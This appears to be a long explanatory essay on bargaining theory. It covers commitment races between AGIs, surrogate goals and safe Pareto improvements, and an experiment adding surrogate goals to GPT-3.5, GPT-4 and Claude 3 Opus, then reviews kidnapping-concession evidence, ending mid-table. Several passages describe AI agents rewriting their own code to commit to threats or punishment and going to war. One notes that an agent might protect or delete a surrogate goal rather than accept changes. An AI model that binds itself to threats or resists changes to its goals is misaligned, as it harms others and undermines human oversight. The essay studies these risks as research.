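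The model doesn't cover how anyone gets this advantage. One commenter thought that whoever commits first wins. Another replied that there is no "first", because an agent's source code already determines what it will do, and the agent can only let others know. A third pointed out that it still matters who learns about whom first, since a commitment can influence only someone who learns of it before making their own.

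Two people can do each other a lot of harm when both assume they have the advantage. *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (Gibbard 1992) describes drivers in Chicken who each ask how well a strategy would do if the other driver foresaw it and responded as well as he could. Holding course seems best to each driver, because the other would then swerve. Both reason this way, so neither swerves and they die in a head-on crash.

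Gibbard traces the mistake to two readings of "if". A rational driver might accept that if he is going to hold course, the other driver expects him to, but it doesn't follow that if he were to hold course, the other driver would have expected it. Gibbard compares this to someone who never gets a sum wrong and has won prizes of $58 and $67, but must tick the correct total to collect them. If he is going to tick $130, then the total is $130, because he is always right. But that gives him no reason to tick $130, because ticking it wouldn't change the total.

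FDT agents use the second reading. They have grounds for it against a reliable predictor like the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail, because her prediction depends on their decision procedure. But two drivers can't both rely on this reading. If each holds course because they expect the other to adapt, neither adapts.

### Commitment races

If the first commitment that the other side learns about wins, both sides have a reason to hurry. In a commitment race, each party gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, worries about what the parties will commit to when they hurry.

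Kokotajlo's post is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Software might bind itself by changing its own code, which people can't do. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she couldn't commit to it.

The agents at risk choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless the damage to their reputation would outweigh the benefit. When two of them meet, the first to learn of the other's commitment can be made to accept the other's terms.

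A driver in a game of chicken could protect herself by wearing a blindfold, so she can't see the other driver throw out his steering wheel. If both wear blindfolds, throwing out the wheel achieves nothing. But a blindfolded driver has to act on whatever she believed beforehand, so putting on the blindfold is also a kind of commitment, and she can make it too early.

In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two AGIs only want to protect themselves. Each thinks about game theory and then modifies itself to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war.

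The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are two standard formulas for a fair deal. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose two settlers are dividing 100 acres. One could farm all of it and the other at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 acres each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each settler two-thirds of what they could farm: about 67 acres for the first and 33 for the second. If each has committed to the formula that favors them, they claim about 117 acres between them, and each thinks the other is bullying them into accepting less than a fair share.

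One objection is that agents capable of such commitments wouldn't be so stupid. Kokotajlo replies that they want to learn more before committing but also want to commit before others do, so they commit sooner than they otherwise would, when they may be less wise than they later become. Another objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo answers that people do so more often where there is no government, and that AGIs could make their threats more credible and might be harder to retaliate against. He doesn't claim that disaster is the likely outcome, only that the stakes justify far more work on preventing it.

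### Two drivers who are 96% sure

Updateless agents may have less need to hurry into commitments, because they can wait, think, and then do whatever they would have wanted to commit to earlier. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that this helps with commitments an agent makes without having thought of something important, but not when both agents deliberately avoid responding to each other's demands. They are then back in a game of Chicken where both choose at once.

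With Samin's payoffs for Chicken, a driver does better by holding course if she is more than about 95.2% sure (99/104) that the other will swerve. At 96%, she expects 0.80 from holding course (0.96 × 5 − 0.04 × 100) and −0.04 from swerving, so she holds course. If the other driver is also 96% sure, he does the same and they crash, whereas both would swerve if they were 95% sure.

Each driver calculated correctly but was wrong about the other, and both had decided not to let anything they saw on the road change their minds. If they had held correct beliefs about each other, they could have reached an equilibrium in which each holds course 5/104 of the time and they crash about once in 430 meetings. But nothing guarantees that two agents start with the same beliefs.

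Drivers who fear a crash less can hold course with less confidence that the other will swerve. If a crash meant a loss of 10 instead of 100, 64% confidence would be enough. DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be normal, because they are riskier than fair ones. The concern is about agents with unusual values, who lose little from conflict or value winning very highly.

### Is there anything to race for?

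Yudkowsky responds that commitment races happen only between agents who behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. If someone insists on $6 of the $10 in the Ultimatum Game, he accepts with a probability just low enough that they average slightly less than the $5 they could have had from an even split, however early they committed. If everyone responds like this, nobody gains by racing to commit first.

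This assumes that the other side will adapt, an assumption DiGiovanni warns against. An opponent could instead apply the same method to your idea of fairness, punishing you in proportion to how far the division you consider fair is from the one it prefers. That would give you an incentive to change what you consider fair. Yudkowsky says that capable agents won't play in a way that rewards being one step ahead, and that he would refuse anything below $9 from an opponent stupid enough to try this. A critic pointed out that the person who refuses also gets nothing.

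Yudkowsky has a more general reason for optimism. He invented timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who understood each other had to betray each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He suggests being equally suspicious of the idea that whoever commits first gets $9. But both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal and only need a way to reach it, whereas players in Chicken and the Ultimatum Game want different deals. DiGiovanni thinks people often overlook this difference and assume that a solution to the first kind of problem will solve the second.

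Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, wrote that he had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general theory. Yudkowsky, who had only described what a solution would have to look like, agreed that there was a basic structural problem he couldn't resolve.

### Learning about the other side

Martín Soto, who has worked on updateless agents with Abram Demski, traces these problems to the trade-off Bob faced when deciding whether to let threats change his mind: responding to what you learn gives others a way to exploit you. An agent can lose bargaining power just by thinking about its opponent. If a driver concludes that the other driver will probably hold course, she has a reason to swerve, and an opponent who foresees her reasoning has a reason to hold course. She may therefore want to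 commit before she thinks any further. She can't avoid this problem by learning everything and then choosing which facts to use, because that choice would depend on everything she had learned.

Yudkowsky's reply, mentioned earlier, was that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning things, except when somebody might accept a loss to punish it for what it knows. Soto accepted this and said that his description of agents who are scared of information had been something of a caricature. An updateless driver can watch the other car as closely as she likes, but she still has to decide whether to swerve if she sees it hold course. Other drivers can exploit her if she would swerve, and she may crash if she wouldn't.

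Soto seems right that Yudkowsky's reply doesn't solve the problem. The two drivers who were 96% sure would have crashed even with a perfect view of each other.

An agent could reduce the risk by working out how to bargain in general before thinking about what particular opponents might do. The risk is also lower if two agents reason alike, because one that decides to think less before committing should expect the other to do the same, which removes some of the advantage.

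### Would capable agents settle on not threatening?

Samin expects almost no commitment races between advanced AI systems. The commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that some facts may break the symmetry in favor of targets, but thinks others may break it in favor of threateners.

Targets have the advantage that they can cooperate with each other, since they all benefit when threats are unprofitable. Fair demands also have an advantage over greedy ones because, as DiGiovanni notes, more agents will accept them, and evolution tends to produce creatures that care about fairness. An agent that expects to meet many such creatures has less reason to become a bully, because it would get into damaging fights and the others might join forces against it. Human societies manage something similar. Most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare in countries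 with working governments.

Threateners have advantages too. In the story of the mayor, the boss loses 1 in a clash and the mayor loses 100, so the boss can risk being wrong far more often. Some threateners care little about conflict or are out of reach of retaliation. And an AI that learned from people how to respond to threats would see many examples of giving in. Governments negotiate with terrorists, and heroes in films regularly hand over what the villain wants.

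Nobody has a method for combining these considerations. Together they make it plausible that most capable agents would avoid threatening each other, but not that intelligence alone would ensure it. Soto compares the problem to playing Go, where a machine that improves gets better at beating humans but not at beating a copy of itself. Smarter agents will find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get slightly more than their share.

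It is also unclear which agents would survive longest. An updateless agent that commits to aggression bets heavily on its early beliefs and may eventually lose everything in a fight. An agent that always adapts avoids those fights but may gradually lose its resources to bullies.

### Stepping down together

Agents that may disagree about what is fair could still agree on a procedure for handling the disagreement. Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposes one. Each party lists outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair. Every later outcome is worse for the party that wrote the list and slightly worse for the other party. They settle on the best outcome that both lists allow.

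In Yudkowsky's example, the list begins with 100 for each party, then 98 for its author and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. Suppose Ann uses this list, and Ben thinks a fair outcome is 110 for him and 90 for Ann. His list starts there and also takes two points from its author and one from the other party at each step. After ten steps, both lists reach 80 for Ann and 90 for Ben.

They have wasted 30 points, but Ben hasn't gained by thinking he deserves more. If he had agreed with Ann, he would have got 100. If he had claimed 120, Ann would have got 60 and Ben 80, so he gets ten fewer points for every extra ten he claims.

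The steps need to be steep enough to deter greed when some people are pushovers. Suppose Ben doesn't know whether he will meet Ann or a pushover who would accept his claim to 110. With the lists above, claiming 110 gains him ten points against a pushover and loses him ten against Ann, so he benefits on average only if more than half the people he meets are pushovers. If each list instead took ten points from its author for every point it took from the other side, Ann and Ben would get about 89 and 99. They would waste less, but claiming 110 would lose Ben only about one point against Ann, so he would benefit on average if more than 10% of people were pushovers.

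In the comments, Armstrong suggested a version without a penalty. It would give Ann 90 and Ben 100, wasting only ten points, but Ben would lose nothing by claiming more. One commenter called the penalty for greed "training wheels" and said agents could reduce it towards zero as they came to understand each other's decision procedures.

DiGiovanni objects that a party may refuse to take part in the procedure if it is confident that the other side will back down. In the example, Clippy, an AI that doesn't share human values, is sure that Friendly, an AI that does, will back down to avoid a fight. If both adopt the procedure, a disagreement no longer leads to a fight, so Friendly can ask for more without risking one. Clippy foresees this, so it opts out.

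Suppose Clippy and Friendly are dividing 200 points and Clippy gets nothing from a fight. Without the procedure, Clippy could demand 150 with a 90% chance that Friendly would give in, for an average of 135. If Friendly adopts Ann's list, Clippy can get at most 100, by claiming an even split. Clippy therefore prefers to keep the risk of a fight, because that risk makes Friendly give in. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy shouldn't be so confident of Friendly giving in, but thinks this needs a separate argument.

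Friendly could promise to ask for no more if Clippy takes part than it would if Clippy didn't. Clippy would then have to check what Friendly would have done in a situation that never arose, which is probably harder than checking an ordinary commitment.

### Commitments that can take in new ideas

Some disasters happen because an agent commits before thinking of a possibility that would have changed its mind. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that when an agent thinks of a new possibility, it should work out what it ought to have believed at the start if it had already thought of it. It should then follow the policy it should have committed to given those beliefs.

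In one version of Chicken, a driver faces an opponent who can predict her perfectly. She loses 1 if she swerves while he holds course, and 10 if they crash. An ordinary predictor holds course only if he foresees that she will swerve, so she plans never to swerve. She hasn't considered that he might be crazy and hold course whatever she does. This occurs to her only when she sees him hold course.

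If a share *u* of predictors are crazy, she loses 10*u* on average by following her plan and 1 by swerving, so she should swerve if *u* is above 10%. This is the same threshold as Bob's for unresponsive threateners, and as in his case, *u* is the share among all the predictors she might have met.

Suppose she decides that she should have put the share at 20%. Swerving then saves her one point on average. But an ordinary predictor can foresee this and hold course just to make her think of crazy predictors. She then swerves and loses 1 to someone who would have swerved if she had refused to reconsider. Macé and colleagues show that no version of the approach can both always follow the best policy by the agent's improved beliefs and be impossible to exploit in this way. They would accept some exploitation, which seems sensible here because the calculation that favors swerving already counts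 the point she loses to ordinary predictors.

The proposal leaves open how she should work out what she ought to have believed. If she gave every new possibility an equal chance, she would estimate that half of predictors are crazy, and she would swerve. Threateners would then have a reason to keep suggesting new possibilities.

Open-mindedness could help the two settlers if neither had heard of the other's formula when they committed, but it doesn't help two drivers who have thought of everything relevant and still misjudge how likely the other is to swerve.

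### Commitments with a delay

Another approach is to delay the point at which commitments become binding. A proposed protocol called Boomerang needs a shared system, perhaps a blockchain or an international body, that records when each party commits. It has three main rules:

- A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, and its maker can cancel it before then.
- Each party submits its final decision in a coded form that nobody can read until the period is over.
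- A party that committed later can make its final decision depend on that of a party that committed earlier, but not the other way round.

Suppose the period is one minute. One second after the race starts, one driver commits to holding course. A second later, before he has seen her commitment, the other driver does the same. In ordinary Chicken they would now certainly crash. Under the protocol, he can submit the decision "if she keeps her commitment, I cancel mine". She keeps hers, so his is cancelled and he swerves.

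The coded messages prevent a second race to announce a final decision. Anyone who learns a party's decision early can cancel that party's commitment, so the party has a strong reason to keep it secret. A further rule lets the two sides use the delay to find a better deal. In the protocol's example, the first driver values winning at 10, and the second driver would lose 20 by swerving. The second driver offers to stop if the first does too, declare her the winner and pay her 1. She gets 11, and he loses only 1.

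The protocol still rewards whoever commits first, so parties would still race to commit, though more safely. It also works only if parties can't easily bind themselves some other way. A driver who can weld her steering wheel in place has no reason to register a commitment she might later be persuaded to cancel. The second driver might also refuse to yield, despite the danger, to get a reputation for ruthlessness. The protocol's designer thinks the hardest part would be getting everyone to use the same system.

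### No hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, questions whether there is any time pressure. It considers artificial superintelligences (ASIs) in distant parts of the universe that interact only through simulations. An ASI needs to commit before it looks at the other's commitment, but it can decide when to look, so it can think for as long as it likes and commit to something reasonable before running the simulation.

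The post also proposes a way to limit the damage if the two sides' commitments are slightly incompatible. Suppose each side claims 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%.

This works well when the two claims add up to only slightly more than 100%. By the same rule, two sides that each claim 60% end up with 20% each, and two that each claim two-thirds end up with nothing. The post assumes that superintelligences would guess each other's claims closely enough to avoid such losses, but DiGiovanni and Soto doubt this.

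Its author soon had doubts too, and on April 13 lowered the estimated chance that the solution works to 75%, because an ASI might accidentally imagine the other side accurately while deciding what to commit to. Three days later, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An ASI might refuse unfair demands in general but yield to anyone who became immovable before realizing that this would work. If everyone makes this exception, agents that commit without thinking get what they want, and the race to commit resumes. Yet making the exception seems harmless because, by definition, nobody in that group became immovable in response to it.

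A commenter replied, much as Samin did about disguised boulders, that a refusal is aimed at the earlier decision to become immovable. This works only if that decision was sensitive to how others would respond, even when the agent making it was too simple to simulate them. The author came to think this might be possible, but was no longer sure that commitment races would end fairly. The author still defended the rule for small overlaps, which limits the damage when both sides have raced to commit.

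Other researchers have also tried to limit the damage. The commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk mentions an argument that agents who can read each other's decision procedures should be able to avoid most of the harm from executed threats, even if they can't prevent the threats. In April 2026 the Center published a research agenda on "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off. One example is giving the target a harmless extra goal for threateners to aim at.

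## Redirecting threats to something harmless

A target can keep giving in as often as before but change what happens when it refuses, so that a threatener who carries out her threat hurts only herself. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann published the idea the following year and called it "surrogate goals".

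In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, a woman wants money but cares more about staying alive. She makes herself care intensely about a new goal, preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A man who would have threatened to kill her can threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay him, because the sphere horrifies her, but if she refuses and he makes it, she is still alive.

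A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to a representative, such as an AI agent. The representative tries to prevent an act that would cost the threatener as much as the real harm but would not affect the person it represents. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of a businessman whose competitor threatens to spend $100 on ads attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. He tells his AI agent to care as much about the competitor burning $100 of her own money as about the ads. The idea suits someone who acts through a representative because people can't easily change what they themselves care about.

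### Why neither side should lose

Suppose Bob has an AI agent that deals with threats for him and gives in to people like Alice half the time. He then makes it treat a threat to burn $500 exactly as it treats a threat to press the button.

| Outcome | Alice | Bob, if she threatens to press the button | Bob, if she threatens to burn $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in | +$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
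| Agent refuses, Alice carries out the threat | −$500 | −$10,000 | $0 |

The agent is equally likely to give in to either threat, and a refusal costs Alice $500 in both cases. She therefore expects to make $250 from either threat, so she has no reason to change how much she demands or how often she makes threats. Bob's expected loss from a threat falls from $5,500 to $500.

He still loses the $500 because the surrogate goal doesn't stop Alice from taking his money. If all threateners were like her, he would do better to refuse every time and lose nothing. But he can combine the two approaches. Suppose the agent gives in 30% of the time, refusing just often enough to deter Alice, and 10% of would-be threateners are unresponsive. Without the surrogate goal, Bob loses an average of $730 per would-be threatener. With it, he loses $30 if the unresponsive ones all switch to burning money.

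Threateners need a reason to switch to the harmless threat. With the payoffs in the table, Alice doesn't care which threat she makes, so she might stick with the button out of habit. Bob could make the agent slightly less likely to give in to threats involving the button, but this would hurt him if a threatener hadn't heard about the surrogate goal. Or he could offer a small discount by having the agent treat $490 burned like a press of the button. Alice then expects $255 from the harmless threat and $250 from the real one.

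### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of what Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. An SPI is "safe" because people can know this without estimating how the bargaining would have gone otherwise.

In the main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. If both send an army to claim it, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. They could also do without armies, but a country with an army would invade one without, so both arm themselves.

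The two parliaments can improve on this by giving their commissions new instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, but each can still send its country's leader to demand the desert. If both leaders demand it, the commissions must treat the result as being as bad as war, although it is worth 1 to each country. The commissions then face the same choice as before, with the same payoffs in their instructions, so they should make the same decisions. Whenever they would have gone to war, the countries now get 1 each instead of −3, and every other outcome is worth the same as before. Each instruction applies only if the other country has given the same one. Otherwise, the commission sends the army.

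To state the definition, write Π(*G*) for the outcome the representatives reach when they play the game *G*, and *u*ᵢ for the real payoff to player *i*. A modified game *G*\* is an SPI on *G* if, with certainty,

*u*ᵢ(Π(*G*\*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(*G*)) for every player *i*.

The proof for the desert example assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse for them than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is plausible for a commission whose pay depends on the payoffs in its instructions, but less obviously so for one that knows the war is imaginary.

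Bob's surrogate goal requires only Bob to change his instructions. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* counts this as an approximate safe Pareto improvement, because the discount that persuades Alice to switch to the harmless threat might also lead her to demand slightly more.

### Surrogate goals compared with refusal

Someone who refuses threats as a policy has to decide which demands are threats and whether refusing would have prevented them. Bob doesn't have to decide either of these things or judge how much Alice deserves. His agent does whatever it would have done anyway, and a threatener who sincerely believes Bob owes her $1,000 can burn her $500 like anyone else.

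Surrogate goals also give threateners less reason to retaliate than a policy of refusing does. Refusal leaves threateners worse off, so they might punish people who adopt the policy, and they would aim the punishment at something the target really cares about. Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate goal first and only then considering tougher measures, so that any punishment for those measures is also deflected onto the surrogate goal.

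However, a surrogate goal only works if the threatener knows about it and believes that the agent has it. The woman with the glass of acid couldn't have aimed her threat at a harmless goal of the teller's. Some unresponsive threateners are therefore as hard to redirect as they are to deter. A sadist is no easier to redirect, because she wants to see Bob lose his money and gets nothing from burning her own. In these cases the surrogate goal leaves Bob no worse off, as long as his agent still responds to real threats as it did before.

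It is also hard to prove that one has a surrogate goal. People usually judge what others care about by what they do. An agent that works hard to prevent platinum spheres wastes its owner's money, but if it ignores them until somebody makes a threat, threateners may doubt that it cares. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes this conflict and suggests that developers might avoid it by making the goals of AI systems visible to everyone. Baumann also considers a goal that switches on only when someone makes a threat. This avoids the waste, but the agent must then tell threats from trades, which brings back part of the problem of defining threats.

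### Matching the cost

The harmless act must be about as bad for the threatener as carrying out the real threat. If it is worse for her, she won't switch, and if it is much less bad, threatening Bob becomes more attractive. Errors in estimating *c* therefore make redirection risky, just as they made it risky to give in with a limited probability.

Suppose pressing the button costs Alice only $300, but Bob thinks it costs $500. If his agent gives in half the time, Alice expects to make $350 by threatening to press the button and $250 by threatening to burn $500, so she still threatens to press the button. To deflect her threat, Bob could have the agent respond the same way to a threat to burn slightly less than $300. But other threateners, for whom pressing the button does cost $500, could use this cheaper threat too. If the agent gives in 30% of the time, they would lose $50 on average by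 threatening to press the button but make at least $90 by threatening to burn the smaller amount. Baumann calls this a genuine tradeoff between deflecting more threats and keeping a strong bargaining position, and *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models it mathematically.

It is harder to decide how expensive the harmless substitute should be when the real threat is a crime. A death threat can lead to prison, while a threat to make a platinum sphere probably can't, so the sphere would have to be expensive enough to make up the difference. The price of platinum could also change.

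A threatener might also combine the two threats to put more pressure on the target. Baumann's remedy is a goal without a maximum, so that a bigger sphere is always worse. A threatener who wants more pressure can then threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a harmless threat like a real one. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. They sampled 20 answers per scenario and counted how often the model advised giving in.

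The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and first required adjusting the models' ordinary behaviour. In early trials, some models never gave in, so they would have treated both threats alike even without a surrogate goal. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. In the final version, the models were instructed to give in to sufficiently serious threats and ignore silly ones.

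The researchers then tried four ways of adding the surrogate goal:

- **A prompt** explained the idea and asked the model to follow it.
- **Fine-tuning**, or further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it would answer the matching real ones. It trained on 69 scenarios and took its test on the other 32.
- **A three-step procedure** asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model rewrote the threat as an ordinary one, then answered the new version in a separate conversation that didn't mention surrogate goals.
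- **A variant of the three-step procedure** used a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned for the rewriting step.

The separate conversation matters because a model that knows nobody will get hurt might be less willing to give in.

The main test compared how often a model gave in to surrogate threats after the change with how often it had given in to real threats before. The score was the average squared difference between the two probabilities, so a score of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting, so its three-step result covers only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left responses to real threats almost unchanged, while the prompt altered them.

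A surrogate goal could also make an agent waste effort on stopping people who burn money for reasons other than making a threat, such as an artist protesting against capitalism. The researchers tested this with 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat.

| Method | Change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | 1–5% at most, depending on the model |
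| Prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | just over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | about 9% |
| Prompt, without step-by-step reasoning | more than 10% |

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The prompt made Claude 3 Opus's scores much worse, apparently because the model refused more questions, but didn't hurt GPT-4's. Oesterheld and colleagues favor the three-step procedure overall.

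The models are old, and the researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024, so the rewriting would probably be easier for current ones. A more important limitation is that no threatener took part. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can treat the two threats alike, but not that anyone would switch to the harmless one. The models could also only give in or refuse, whereas a real business could answer negative ads with positive ones. It isn't clear what the equivalent response would be when a competitor burns her own money.

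### The temptation to get tougher

Once Alice has switched, Bob loses nothing when his agent refuses, so he would like it to refuse every time. If Alice sees him make that change, she will go back to the button. Bob might also unintentionally choose a more stubborn agent the next time he needs one, because stubbornness no longer seems dangerous.

This can hurt him as well as Alice. Suppose his new agent gives in only 10% of the time, and someone who has never heard of his surrogate goal threatens to press the button. He loses $9,100 on average, compared with $5,500 when the agent gave in half the time.

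DiGiovanni's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as an open problem. The other side will agree to an SPI only if agreeing doesn't lead to higher demands, but it is unclear what that requires. One proposal is that an agent should demand what it would have demanded if the other side hadn't taken part. A stricter one is that it should demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60% of a pie from everyone meets the first condition. But if it chose 60% because it expected most conflicts to be harmless, and would otherwise have asked for 50%, it fails the second. DiGiovanni finds the argument for the stricter condition less clear, though that condition would protect Bob from the mistake with the stubborn agent.

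### What else remains unsolved

Two sides may agree to replace war with something harmless but disagree about what. The stronger country might want a simulated war, and the weaker one a coin toss. This could bring back the bargaining problem they were trying to escape. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part and none would end up worse off than if it had given the others everything they demanded. The result assumes that the agents commit simultaneously and can verify how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments. Each must also expect that agents who opt out won't bargain harder against those who take part. The agenda includes the question of how far these assumptions can be relaxed.

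The argument for using SPIs at all is also incomplete, because showing that a surrogate goal beats Bob's usual way of handling threats doesn't show that it beats every alternative. If he could deter Alice by refusing, he would do better to refuse than to adopt a surrogate goal that leaves him paying her half the time.

Yudkowsky, who thought of a similar idea independently, objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would want to protect that goal too. It could give itself a second surrogate goal, or delete the first so that nobody could threaten it. Baumann answers that the agent should commit itself to keeping its new goals, though it is uncertain how to do this without blocking useful changes. An updateless agent may not need to change its goals, because it can follow the policy of responding to threats as if it had the surrogate goal.

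Finally, developers or early AI systems could rule out SPIs by accident. A company might sensibly forbid its AI from changing its values without human approval. But if a war had left nobody to ask, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that case.

The order of commitments may also matter. An agent that already has a surrogate goal cares about the threats its demands will provoke, so it has a reason to moderate those demands. An owner who fixes the agent's demands before giving it a surrogate goal has no such reason, because he knows that any threats will soon be harmless. Surrogate goals may therefore work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments, and an agent in a commitment race could lose this option by committing too early.

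## Evidence from kidnapping and ransomware

Nobody has tried surrogate goals on real threateners, but governments and companies have tried refusal. The United States has publicly refused to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers since 1973, and many companies refuse to pay ransomware gangs. Their experience is evidence about whether refusing reduces threats and whether people who say they will refuse actually do.

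### When a pledge not to negotiate works

Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* when a government would want to commit itself never to negotiate with hostage-takers. In their game, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, which makes attempts to take hostages more likely to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to try. If they succeed, the government either concedes or refuses.

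Write θ for the chance that an attempt fails and *f* for what the terrorists lose if it does. With *p*, *g* and *c* as in the extortion game, they expect to gain from an attempt when

(1 − θ)[*pg* − (1 − *p*)*c*] − θ*f* > 0.

If the government never concedes, *p* is zero. The left-hand side is then negative as long as *c* and *f* are positive, so nobody takes hostages. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, list four conditions that the pledge depends on:

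- The terrorists believe it.
- Neither side is uncertain about the payoffs, so the government knows beforehand what refusing will cost.
- The terrorists gain only from concessions.
- The government spends enough on protection to stop attempts from succeeding.

They consider all four doubtful in practice. In the formula, protection matters only if one of the other conditions fails.

The pledge can fail because some hostages are worth more than others. Suppose conceding would do a government 40 units of harm and losing an ordinary hostage would do 20, so it refuses. If the hostages are a class of schoolchildren, losing them might do 200 units of harm, and it concedes. Israel, which had a policy of not negotiating, was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren taken at Maalot in 1974. Terrorists can gain even if they rarely capture such hostages. If they manage it one time in ten, the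 probability of a concession, *p*, is 10%. When they gain 30 from a concession and lose 2 from a refusal, trying is worthwhile if *p* is above 2/32, or about 6%, unless attempts often fail. Sandler and Arce conclude that a government would have to give up its discretion, perhaps through a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for conceding.

The pledge can also fail if terrorists want more than concessions. Suppose a refused hostage-taking still brings them publicity worth 3, which makes *c* equal to −3, and a failed attempt costs them 6. Even if the government never concedes, they gain from trying whenever θ is below one third, so only protection that raises θ can deter them. If they also welcome martyrdom, they may gain from failure too, and then nothing in the model deters them.

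Laster (2013), in *Calculating Terror*, studies a later model with two types of terrorist. "Kidnappers" take hostages only if they expect the government to concede. "Killers" always take hostages, and kill them even if the government concedes. Killers are unresponsive, but the unresponsive threateners Bob faced left him alone if he paid. Paying a killer saves nobody, so if all unresponsive threateners were killers, refusing would be the better policy no matter how many there were. The threshold on *u* therefore matters only for unresponsive threateners who would keep a deal.

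### Did the American policy reduce kidnappings?

In March 1973, members of Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum. Their demands included the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and a few hours later the terrorists murdered both diplomats. Refusing concessions has been American policy ever since.

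*Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a review for the research organisation RAND, finds little evidence that the policy deters kidnappings. One database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, with 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s. Britain, which also refuses concessions, had the second-highest count, at 149. France and Germany, which reportedly pay, had 143 and 108. These counts aren't adjusted for how many people from each country were living or travelling in dangerous places, so they can't show that refusing concessions increases kidnappings either.

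Jenkins also compares three South American countries. In 1969, Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador. Kidnappers then seized other diplomats, and Brazil released 40 prisoners for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. This suggests that concessions encourage threats, but kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, where the government refused to make concessions. Argentina's government refused too, so the guerrillas turned to companies. The companies paid, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in all three countries. Jenkins thinks this was mainly because the governments destroyed the groups responsible, often brutally.

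Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, give the best evidence on the other side. They compared the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union, and with ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms. They used a statistical model to find dates when the rate of kidnappings changed, and to estimate how terrorists' success in winning concessions affected later kidnappings. For 2001–2013, they found that such successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978–2013, the figure was 26% to 57%.

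These findings are compatible with Jenkins's counts. Brandt and colleagues claim only that there would have been more kidnappings if the United States had conceded more often, not that refusal stopped the kidnapping of Americans. Raw counts can't test whether more concessions would have led to more kidnappings. But the estimate could be too high if something else made both kidnappings and ransoms more common. Al-Qaeda's kidnappers, for example, were active in former French colonies in North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans.

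The policies also differed less in practice than on paper. Jenkins reports how often the kidnappers in the study won concessions:

| Hostages from | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
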